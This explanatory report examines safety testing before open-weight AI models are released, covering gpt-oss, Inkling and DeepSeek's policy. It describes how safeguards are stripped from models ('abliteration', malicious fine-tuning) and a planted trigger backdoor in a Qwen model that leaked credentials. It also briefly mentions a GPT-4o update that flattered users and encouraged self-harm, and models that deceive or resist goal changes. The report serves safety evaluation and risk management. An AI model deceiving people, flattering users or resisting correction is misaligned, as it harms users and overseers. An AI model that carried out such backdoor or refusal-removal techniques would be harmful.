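# Safety testing before the release of open-weight AI models

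## Why releasing the weights moves the testing forward

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In pre-release safety testing, the developer examines how the model behaves in ordinary use and what harm someone could deliberately do with it, while the developer still holds the only copy. Companies that keep their models on their own servers also test before launch, but they can continue testing and repairing a model for as long as it is in service. Once the weights are public, most later repairs don't reach people who already have a copy, so the developer has to do the corresponding testing and repair before release.

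### Weights, hosted access and fine-tuning

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of a word should come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers used to make those predictions. Training adjusts them little by little until the output is good enough. The developer then saves them to files, and engineers call any such saved version a checkpoint. Someone who has the files, the software to run them and a computer with enough memory has the whole model. The memory needed varies by model. When the American company OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, VentureBeat reported that the larger, gpt-oss-120b, would run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, on a consumer laptop.

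Users of a hosted model never receive its files. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and the provider's machines send back the answer. Because all traffic passes through those machines, the provider can add filters, monitoring and account bans. These service-layer safeguards stay on the server. Anthropic, which makes the hosted model Claude, applied them in 2026 after discovering activity on Claude that could have supported biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

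Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Developers use it for purposes such as refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model for their own purposes. A hospital might adapt it to its paperwork, and someone else might train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

That freedom is also the main attraction of open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping the most capable systems closed, but it credits open weights with private local use, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers. In the summer of 2026, according to CBS News, Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards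 on leading closed models misclassified its reverse-engineering work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

Access to a model can range from internal use through hosted services to full publication of its weights, data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary where the weights become publicly available. It lists five properties of models beyond that point: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run them locally, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor use. The first three account for most of the benefits, and the last two for most of the difficulty of fixing problems after release.

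### One defect, two kinds of release

Suppose an outside researcher reports a defect a month after a chat model's launch. The model refuses to write fraudulent letters in English, but it writes persuasive ones, tailored to the victim, when asked in a language that the refusal training barely covered.

If the model is hosted, the provider can put a crude filter for such requests on its servers within hours, while engineers prepare a better one. It can search whatever logs it keeps for people who found the gap earlier and close their accounts. If the previous version did not have the defect, the provider can go back to it. Meanwhile, it can fine-tune the model on refusals in the neglected language and deploy the result without users having to install anything. If all this fails, it can switch the model off.

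*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The first was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. OpenAI reverted to an earlier version after outside evaluation found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The second was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when the paper was written. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way, whatever anyone had found.

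If the same defect is in published weights, the developer can fine-tune the model just as well and publish a corrected checkpoint the same week. It can also tighten the licence, delete its own download page and ask other sites to delete theirs. But every copy that people have already downloaded will keep writing the letters.

| Response to the defect | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
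| Filter requests and answers | The provider adds the filter on its servers, and it covers all users at once | The developer can publish a filter beside the weights; anyone running the model can leave it out |
| Retrain | The provider puts the corrected version in place of the old one | The developer publishes a corrected checkpoint; old copies stay in use until their holders replace them |
| Roll back | The provider restores an earlier version for everybody | The developer can recommend an earlier version but cannot restore it on other people's machines |
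| Investigate misuse | The provider searches its own records | The developer depends on what outsiders notice and report |
| Ban or limit users | The provider closes or slows accounts | The developer has no accounts to close |
| Change the terms | New terms apply to everyone who keeps using the service | A new licence applies to new releases; people with old copies generally keep the old terms |
| Withdraw the model | The provider shuts it down and use stops | The developer removes its files and asks hosting sites to do likewise; downloaded copies keep working |

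Changing a licence is a weaker remedy than it looks. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence whose copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable. Many developers now prefer licences with acceptable-use policies, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that these were displacing permissive licences. An acceptable-use policy gives the developer grounds for complaint against a fraudster, but the developer must find the fraudster before acting on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers of open weights cannot trace particular instances of misuse to a source.

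The right-hand column describes only downloaded copies. MAIAM likewise says that after a download the developer loses each lever "with respect to that copy". Some people instead use open-weight models through a hosted service. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes weights and also runs its own API. OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss through its API or ChatGPT, but other companies host it. Any of these hosts can filter, log and ban on its own service, but a user it turns away can go to another host or run the model at home.

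Iterative deployment means repeatedly releasing a system, watching its use and correcting it. Developers of hosted and open-weight models can both do this, but they differ in what they can observe and correct, as the table describes. A host observes use directly and corrects the version in service. A developer of open weights learns about use from outside reports, or from any hosted version it runs, and corrects the next version it publishes.

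### Whether a correction needs an entirely new model

A developer can repair most defects in an open-weight model by training the existing weights a little further, which costs far less than building a new model. OpenAI has released two models called gpt-oss-safeguard for a different job, safety reasoning, and describes them as built upon gpt-oss. Teaching gpt-oss to refuse to help with fraud in one more language would be a smaller change.

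The premise is closer to the truth for defects that arise in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Casper and colleagues observe that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase and that the knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. If a developer tries to filter dangerous material out of the training data and the filtering fails, the developer may not find out until the end of a long run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A hosted provider faces the same cost, but it can keep a filter in front of the model while it decides whether to retrain.

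The more serious limit on a revision is that it protects only where somebody adopts it, since a file of weights doesn't update itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosts can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas open-weight developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Companies that build products on an open-weight model also inherit its flaws, and many of them build on a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models fine-tuned from another model accounted for 21% of downloads and models made by continued pretraining for 16%, while 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. When the original developer publishes a correction, whoever maintains each derivative has to repeat the modification on the new checkpoint or leave the flaw in.

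Who switches to a corrected version depends on whom the defect hurts. If GPT-4o's flattery had appeared in an open-weight model, most businesses running it would have had good reason to switch. With the fraud defect, the bank whose assistant runs on the model will update, but the fraudster will keep the old file. He may even learn what the old file is useful for from the note released with the correction. Correcting open weights after release therefore works tolerably well against accidents but poorly against deliberate misuse, so the developer most needs test results on deliberate misuse before release.

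### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that generate images from written descriptions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. An earlier report by the Observatory and the child-safety organisation Thorn had found that open image models made it possible to create realistic imagery of this kind.

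With the weights already released, the Stanford researchers recommended deprecating models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures and ceasing their distribution "where feasible", according to a passage quoted by Courthouse News. Fortune (2023) reported that newer releases of Stable Diffusion made harmful output much harder to produce, but people who wanted explicit images had little use for those releases. The Stanford team identified an older, lightly filtered version as the most popular model for making such images.

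That older version stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. The New York company Runway ML took it down in late August 2024, ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained, but a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had written to the company days earlier to ask why the model was still available, so it is somewhat unclear why Runway acted when it did. More than a year later, the AI newsletter Transformer, in *The problem with DeepSeek*, described Stable Diffusion 1.5 as still circulating widely. Transformer gives no count of copies, but its claim is consistent with what happened at the model-sharing site Civitai. After Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, its users organised to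 save the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, 404 Media found.

Image generators are a harder case for the developer because they tend to have far fewer parameters than language models, so more people can run and alter them at home. The very largest open-weight language models need expensive hardware and some expertise, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Fewer people can therefore exploit an old copy of such a model, but the developer still has no way to retrieve it.

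A much earlier check could have helped. The Stanford researchers recommend that anyone assembling such a dataset compare the images against lists of known abuse material. David Thiel, who wrote the report, said in an interview quoted by Fortune that a dataset scraped from the whole internet should not have been open-sourced "without a lot more rigorous attention".

### The modified copies of gpt-oss

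OpenAI foresaw that attackers could alter gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models to describe their training, tests and limits, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI released the models on 5 August 2025, after a delay for further safety tests.

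In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, put the number of "abliterated" versions that had emerged since release in the hundreds. An abliterated model is one that someone has altered so that it stops refusing requests (the word blends "ablation" and "obliteration"). They do not explain how they counted, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude.

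Broader surveys make it believable, though they cover all model families together. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 entries on Hugging Face, as of 9 September 2025, for language models that someone had apparently modified to weaken their safeguards. Together they had at least 43.1 million downloads. The search terms were broad (they included "roleplay"), one user may download a model many times, and gpt-oss was then only five weeks old, so it can account for very little of that total. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original models with safeguards removed, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. An AI model did the sorting and no person checked its accuracy, so the totals are somewhat uncertain.

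The repackaged copies matter most for a developer hoping to undo a release, because they sit under other accounts and on other sites and remain after the source is deleted. One account that had published 936 of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of these remain elsewhere.

None of these figures measures harm. The closest 10a Labs comes is a count of 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend models with their safeguards removed. It classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but a project's existence does not show that it harmed anyone. The danger of an altered copy depends on what the model can do once it no longer refuses requests. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might, while it could still withhold the weights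 if the results were bad.

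## Setting the release bar and deciding who applies it

OpenAI could learn something useful from attacking gpt-oss-120b only if it had some idea which results would keep the weights private. A release bar is a condition, set in advance, that a model must meet before its developer publishes the weights. Setting it early helps because a test score rarely shows by itself whether a model is safe enough to release. If a model correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about laboratory work, a team that hopes to launch next week can find reasons why 60% is tolerable, and it would probably have done the same for 70%.

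A hosted model that falls slightly short of its release bar can still launch behind stricter filters, but an open-weight model has to meet the bar on its own.

### From "safe enough" to a question that tests can answer

No single test covers every harm a model might do, from rude replies to helping someone start a pandemic, so developers choose domains of harm and set a bar for each. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which a model would help to build better models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied gpt-oss closely in biology and cybersecurity. It left out self-improvement because the model was not close to that threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

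The domains a developer chooses limit which harms can stop a release. Stable Diffusion 1.5 became notorious for images of child sexual abuse, a harm that falls under none of OpenAI's three domains. A developer that sets bars only for catastrophes needs another rule for such harms, or it will have no agreed reason to hold a model back when they appear in testing.

Next the developer has to decide what kind of attacker to test against. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since an attacker who could would have little need for gpt-oss. A developer that assumed an attacker with little skill and only a laptop would run cheaper tests and pass more models.

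OpenAI's bar in biology, however, concerns novices. The two assumptions are compatible because the person who alters a model and the person who misuses it can be different people. Someone with money and skill could remove the refusals, add biological training and upload the result, and a novice could then download it. Thousands of altered models already circulate on Hugging Face, so the biological training is the only hypothetical step.

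Specifying a domain, an attacker and a threshold turns the vague question into something like this: would gpt-oss give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat after a skilled and well-funded attacker had retrained it for biology? Because OpenAI could not reasonably ask novices to try, Wallace and colleagues used indirect tests, including whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols and whether it has the practical know-how that specialists seldom write down.

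Proxy tests of this kind provide better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. According to Wallace and colleagues, poor performance on their cybersecurity exercises strongly suggests that a model lacks skills an autonomous attack would need, but good performance would not prove that it had reached the dangerous level. That is convenient while models do poorly. Once a model does well, the developer loses its evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger, and someone has to decide what to do without clear evidence either way.

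### Absolute thresholds and marginal risk

An absolute threshold is a level of dangerous capability that rules out release, whatever other models can do. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. The two standards lead to the same decision for most models. They lead to different decisions when a developer finds that its new model could give a novice serious help with a pathogen, and a rival published the weights of an equally capable model last month. The developer can't release its weights under an absolute threshold, but it may under a marginal-risk standard, since anyone who wants that help can already download the rival's model.

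The best argument for the marginal standard is that withholding such a model appears to prevent no harm, because an attacker can use the rival's model instead. Withholding it also hurts hospitals that want to keep their records in the building and researchers who want to inspect the weights. The marginal standard is also easier to apply. A developer can run the same test on its own model and the competition's and compare the scores, without knowing which score corresponds to a real attack. If the test is somewhat too easy, it raises both scores.

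Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because so little can be done once the weights are out. Presumably they think the size of what a new model adds matters more in an open release because attackers get all of it, whereas a host's safeguards would block part of it. Irreversibility could also be seen as a reason to use a fixed limit instead.

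One argument for an absolute threshold is that the harm to victims depends on what an attacker can do, regardless of which company made it possible first. It also keeps one careless developer from lowering the standard for everyone else. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have tested the model without reporting it, and Transformer thought the model unlikely to be dangerous. But it worried that such releases would lead other companies to argue, "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?" Under a purely marginal standard, there is no good answer to that question.

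A second dangerous model may also add risk, even if it gets the same scores as the first. It may run on cheaper hardware, handle photographs as well as text, or be easier to fine-tune. Each of these differences makes the model usable by people who could not use the first one.

Absolute thresholds also have a serious weakness, because nobody knows quite where to set them. DeepSeek acknowledges this uncertainty about its red lines, the levels of risk it will not accept. According to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still taking shape. Setting a threshold too low keeps useful models from people without making anyone safer, while one that is too high is worse than none if it reassures people.

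An absolute threshold can turn into a marginal one, depending on what a model is compared with. OpenAI's biology threshold is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", meaning help they would not otherwise have had. This threshold stays fixed if the comparison is a novice with a search engine and some textbooks, but it rises with every release if the novice already has last month's best open-weight model. A developer can prevent the rise by defining the threshold as help beyond what a novice could manage with no AI model.

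A marginal standard needs similar care over which models count as existing alternatives. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open-weight models and with a version of o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, that does not refuse requests. They treat that version as an upper limit on what someone could extract from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent pieces. An attacker using the hosted o3 would get less and might lose their account. A developer that counts hosted models as alternatives without allowing for these obstacles will therefore understate what its own open release adds.

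Neither standard is enough alone. A marginal comparison provides reasonable evidence about a single model that is well behind others, but little evidence about a leading model, and it cannot show how risk builds up over a long series of releases. An absolute threshold covers those cases, provided whoever sets it can justify the level.

### OpenAI's "High" level and gpt-oss

OpenAI used both standards for gpt-oss. The absolute one came from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices the uplift described above. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work at a larger scale.

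A model at the High capability level can still be released in some forms. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology and chemistry when it tested gpt-oss. Service-layer safeguards could compensate for that capability in a hosted product but not in published weights, so the same level came much closer to ruling out an open-weight release.

No benchmark score defines High, so Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If gpt-oss still did worse than o3 after the most damaging fine-tuning they could manage, it was presumably below High as well. On the whole, it did do worse. The argument is simple, but it depends on the earlier verdict on o3 being correct. It will also stop working once OpenAI wants to publish a model that beats every model it has judged to be below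 High.

For the marginal comparison, Wallace and colleagues chose three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They added Perplexity Deep Research, apparently a version of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, to estimate how much better an open model would do with a browser. They also included scores from human experts where available. They did not give the rival models the malicious training that gpt-oss received, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Erring in that direction is right for a safety test. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

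The conclusion depends on what "substantially" means, and Wallace and colleagues do not state how large an increase in biological capability would have been too large. A reader who thinks any increase is unacceptable could take the same results as grounds for withholding the weights.

### Thinking Machines' question about Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. They were not among the most capable models available, which influenced the bar for releasing them. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the main question was whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

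That is a marginal standard that compares a model only with others that people can download. Excluding hosted models makes the bar stricter, because a dangerous ability found only behind their filters does not count as already available.

Evidence that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability helps to meet such a bar, but Thinking Machines calls that finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether harmful capability could be meaningfully easier to use because Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text, is easy to customise, and is accessible. For example, suppose two models contain the same information about a dangerous procedure, but only one accepts photographs. A novice who does not know which details of a failed experiment to describe would get more help from the model that accepts a photograph of it, though the two might score the same on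 a written test.

The evidence came from Thinking Machines' own tests, from four outside organisations and from versions of both models that the company had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The internal tests went well beyond catastrophic risks to include direct requests for harmful content, misuse of the model's ability to operate software tools, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with harmless look-alikes. The look-alikes show whether a model has learned to refuse anything that mentions a knife, for example, instead of recognising which requests are harmful. Testing in many languages might also have caught a defect like the fraudulent letters.

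Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, partly because people defending computer systems and public health already have to cope with models at least as strong. This reasoning is sound for a developer following others, but if earlier developers released too much, a newcomer can meet the bar just by matching them.

Thinking Machines does not treat the Inkling test as a rule for all future models, and it expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier. More broadly, it proposes considering both the model and whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. A model that is too risky this year might become publishable when those defences improve. This standard is also relative, but it depends on the state of the defences rather than on what competitors have published. Thinking Machines says that it does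 not yet know how to measure readiness, what evidence should justify wider access or what change should halt it, and it plans to publish criteria for stopping. Until it does, its bar for Inkling is more a careful judgement about one release than a standard that an outsider could apply to the next.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published its rules on 3 December 2026, a year after the v3.2 release that had troubled Transformer. The 12-page document summarises an internal policy and covers four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that DeepSeek includes in this domain models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals.

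DeepSeek makes separate decisions about publishing a model's weights and offering access through its website or API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that approval for the hosted service does not extend to the weights, so customers may one day be able to use a DeepSeek model but not download it. The article also quotes DeepSeek as writing that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions. The company therefore presumes that the model will be released in some form.

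In each domain, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This distinction is useful for assessing accidents and loss of control, but it offers less reassurance about misuse of open weights, because an attacker can change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning it.

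*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every DeepSeek model considered for open release must also be tested without service-layer safeguards. These tests come closer to what a downloader will have than tests of DeepSeek's chatbot would. On their own, they do not show the worst case, because switching off a server's filters leaves the model's refusal training in place, and the people DeepSeek has most reason to worry about will remove that too.

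The results then place the model in one of three levels. In each domain, DeepSeek compares it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models available only through controlled interfaces. The model's overall ranking does not count, so a model that is mediocre at most things can still face the strictest conditions because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

| Level in a domain | Measured capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
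|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight reference model, but below the frontier reference set | DeepSeek analyses the remaining risk against its red lines, applies safeguards strictly (preferring those that still work after release), considers a staged release and obtains its ethics committee's approval |
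| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier reference set | The red-line analysis must show a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally; the committee must also approve |

The conditions for L2 come from 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the record of the margin for L3 as written and traceable.

A safety margin is the distance between the risk that remains after all safeguards and the red line. DeepSeek describes this in words, but a numerical example can illustrate it. Suppose the red line is 50 points on some scale and the tests could be wrong by 3 points either way. A model measured at 48 might really be at 51, over the line, while a model measured at 40 would have a margin. 程 rightly asks how DeepSeek will quantify the margin in practice, since a margin that nobody can quantify is hard to distinguish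 from optimism.

The policy combines the two standards. DeepSeek compares a model with others to decide how closely to review it, then uses a red line to decide whether an L3 model may be released. This saves effort, because a company that releases many models can't fully review each one. The weakness is that the levels sort models by rank, which is only loosely related to danger. When even the best models were very bad at hacking, the best of them would still have reached L3. If several dangerous models were already available for download, a slightly weaker one would be L1 and get the lightest review.

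### How a baseline drifts

The last possibility can result from a series of individually acceptable releases. Suppose several developers follow the same marginal rule, which allows a new model to score up to 3 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous capability. Suppose also that the best open-weight model currently scores 40, and that experts have good reason to regard 50 as the score at which a novice starts to get serious help.

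| Release | Best open model beforehand | New model's score | Increase over the best model | Increase since the start | Marginal rule (at most 3) | Absolute bar (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 43 | 3 | 3 | Passes | Below |
| Second | 43 | 46 | 3 | 6 | Passes | Below |
| Third | 46 | 49 | 3 | 9 | Passes | Below |
| Fourth | 49 | 52 | 3 | 12 | Passes | Above |

Every developer has followed the rule, but the fourth release has still crossed the line. If four companies made one release each, none added more than 3 points, and each can truthfully say that its model was only a little stronger than what people could already download. A smaller allowance only delays this. At 1 point per release, the tenth model reaches 50.

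The numbers are invented, but steps of this size do occur. Wallace and colleagues report that, on biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Points on those tests do not translate into points in the table, and one such step is not evidence of drift. It does show that a careful developer may accept an addition as large as the one in the example.

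The simplest way to stop the drift is to freeze the baseline. The developers could agree to measure every new model against 40, the best score on the day they adopted the rule, and to allow a total increase of 9. The third release would pass and the fourth would fail. But this is equivalent to an absolute threshold of 49, and it gives up the main attraction of the marginal standard, which was to compare a release with the alternatives people really have. Drift is hard to fix within a marginal standard because some number has to stay constant.

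OpenAI addressed this for gpt-oss by running an absolute test alongside the marginal one. In the example, the absolute test would have stopped the fourth release, provided that OpenAI's definition of High did not also shift with the alternatives available to a novice.

DeepSeek addresses this partly through record-keeping. 程 reports that its risk estimates for each identified harm cover severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution. The published summary does not appear to set a ceiling on cumulative contribution. If that term means the total added over successive releases, the file for the fourth model in the table would show a marginal contribution of 3 points and a cumulative contribution of 12. A committee member who saw only the 3 might approve the model, while seeing the 12 would at least prompt a question. Recording the total does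 not limit it, and DeepSeek relies on its red lines for that.

In the example, DeepSeek's levels would at first work better than the simple rule. Each of the four models beats the best open-weight model, so each would be at least L2 and would need a red-line analysis. If DeepSeek had drawn its line at 50 and applied it honestly, it would have stopped the fourth model. But DeepSeek cannot stop another company from publishing a model that scores 52. After that, a DeepSeek model scoring 51 would be L1, even though the line would have blocked it a month before. Releasing it could be justified, since it adds little to what is already available. Thinking Machines' extra questions about accessibility and ease of use would be worth asking at that point, because they might show that a novice could run the weaker model but not the stronger one.

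The reference models can change quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. If open-weight models stay about that far behind, a score that matches the frontier today will match the best downloadable model in roughly eight months. A model with that score would go from L3 to L2, and soon afterwards to L1, even though the model itself had not changed. CAISI's estimate covers capabilities in aggregate, whereas DeepSeek assigns levels by domain. The lag in cybersecurity could be longer or shorter.

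Eight months is not long for defenders to prepare. Thinking Machines notes that in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare defences. If open-weight developers match Mythos Preview within a year or so, those organisations will have had about that long to patch their systems before attackers can run a comparable model on their own hardware. A fixed release bar might give them more time if enough developers kept to it, but a bar that refers only to the best open model does not.

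### Who can say no

A release bar also needs someone with the authority to block a release. The people who run the tests don't always make that decision. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, say their paper does not give the final determination about gpt-oss, which OpenAI reached through a wider process that also considered threat models and available safeguards. Testers who aren't responsible for the launch date have less reason to judge the results leniently, but separating the two roles also means that other considerations can outweigh a bad result. Thinking Machines reports its conclusion on Inkling as the company's own and does not name a person or body who could have blocked the release.

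DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee of at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. The committee must approve the weights of any model at L2 or L3.

This makes a specific committee responsible for refusing a release, which is better than leaving the decision to whoever happens to be present. But the committee both implements the policy and supervises its implementation. Its regular members are all insiders, and the product team has an obvious interest in launching. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep strictly to safety commitments they wrote themselves when those commitments conflict with commercial interests. The written record of the safety margin may help, because it documents any member's approval of a thin margin,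 though for now only people at DeepSeek can read it.

If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek will not proceed with that release. It can suspend the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Because DeepSeek judges hosted and open-weight releases separately, it may also be able to offer the model as a hosted service without releasing the weights, an option Inc. Russia also notes.

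Suspension is the easiest of these to order and to misuse. Waiting makes sense if DeepSeek uses the time to improve the model or if defenders use it to patch their systems. Under a relative standard, though, a company can also wait for competitors to catch up. An L3 model will drop to L2 without any changes if the frontier advances, so it will look safer on paper although it is exactly as dangerous as before. DeepSeek's red-line analysis guards against this only if the red lines stay fixed when the reference models change.

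The developer can release another version instead if a suitable one exists, such as a smaller model or a checkpoint from before the worrying ability appeared, but it would need to test that version from the start. Removing a capability seems more attractive because the developer keeps most of what it has paid for. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Thinking Machines is hopeful about removing dangerous knowledge in biology, where much of it consists of specific findings and protocols that a model learns from specific documents. It still considers this an open research question, since a capable model might work out what its developers left out.

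Leaving documents out also has to happen before or during pretraining. If the committee first sees test results in the week before launch, the developer would need a new training run to use that remedy, and the members must choose between delaying the release and applying the bar leniently.

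## Fitting the tests into the training schedule

If a developer plans backwards from the publication date, each test result can arrive while there is still time to fix any problems, and the developer can avoid having to choose between delaying the release and judging the results leniently. The calendar below applies this approach to a hypothetical model the size of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With 1,000 of those chips, the run would last about three months, and at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $4.2 million. The other durations in the calendar are rough guesses.

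| Weeks before publication | Work | Faults the developer can still repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 26 | Choose the training data and filter it | Illegal images, dangerous protocols, neglected languages | Staff time, and some useful data lost along with the bad |
| 26 to 13 | Pretrain the model and test interim checkpoints | Dangerous knowledge that appears early in the run | The computing done since the last good checkpoint |
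| 26 to 13, in parallel | Rehearse the later tests on an earlier model | Mistakes in the tests themselves | A few weeks of work, with no delay to the launch |
| 13 to 6 | Repair rounds: train, test, attack, train again | Missing refusals, flattery, careless use of tools | Days of extra training per round, plus repeated tests |
| 6 to 3 | Test the final weights, including malicious fine-tuning | The same faults, but any repair creates new weights | Another repair round and another set of final tests |
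| 3 to 0 | Nothing (the reserve) | Whatever the final tests found, if one more round can repair it | Three weeks of waiting if the news is good |

The effort needed to fix a problem rises most sharply when pretraining begins. Leaving a document out beforehand takes almost no work, while removing its influence afterwards may take another full run. Checking images against lists of known abuse material, as the Stanford researchers recommended, therefore belongs in the first row. For gpt-oss, OpenAI saved time at this stage by reusing the filters for hazardous material that it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI could measure the effect of that cut only once it had a trained model to test, and the effect was slight.

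Tests on interim checkpoints can give an early warning, but they can't show that the finished model will be safe. A half-trained model has been trained on only part of the data, so a low score on dangerous knowledge may just mean that the relevant documents come later. A high score is a good reason to stop training. The developer can then remove the relevant documents from the remaining data and resume from the last checkpoint that had a low score. With the chips and prices assumed above, going back one week wastes about $340,000, far less than $4.2 million.

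Once the developer has chosen the final weights, it has to stop changing them, because the test results apply only to the file that the testers had. It can also sign that file cryptographically so that anyone can check that a download matches it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to make this check before they examine a model's behaviour. One reason is that behavioural tests may miss a hidden backdoor. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery planted one in a small Qwen model, which then leaked a project's credentials when given a trigger.

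The reserve should be as long as the longest repair that the remaining tests could show to be necessary. A three-week reserve covers another round of repairs but not another three months of pretraining. A developer that doesn't run its first biology test until it has the final weights therefore has far too little time in reserve, even if its schedule seems to have some slack.

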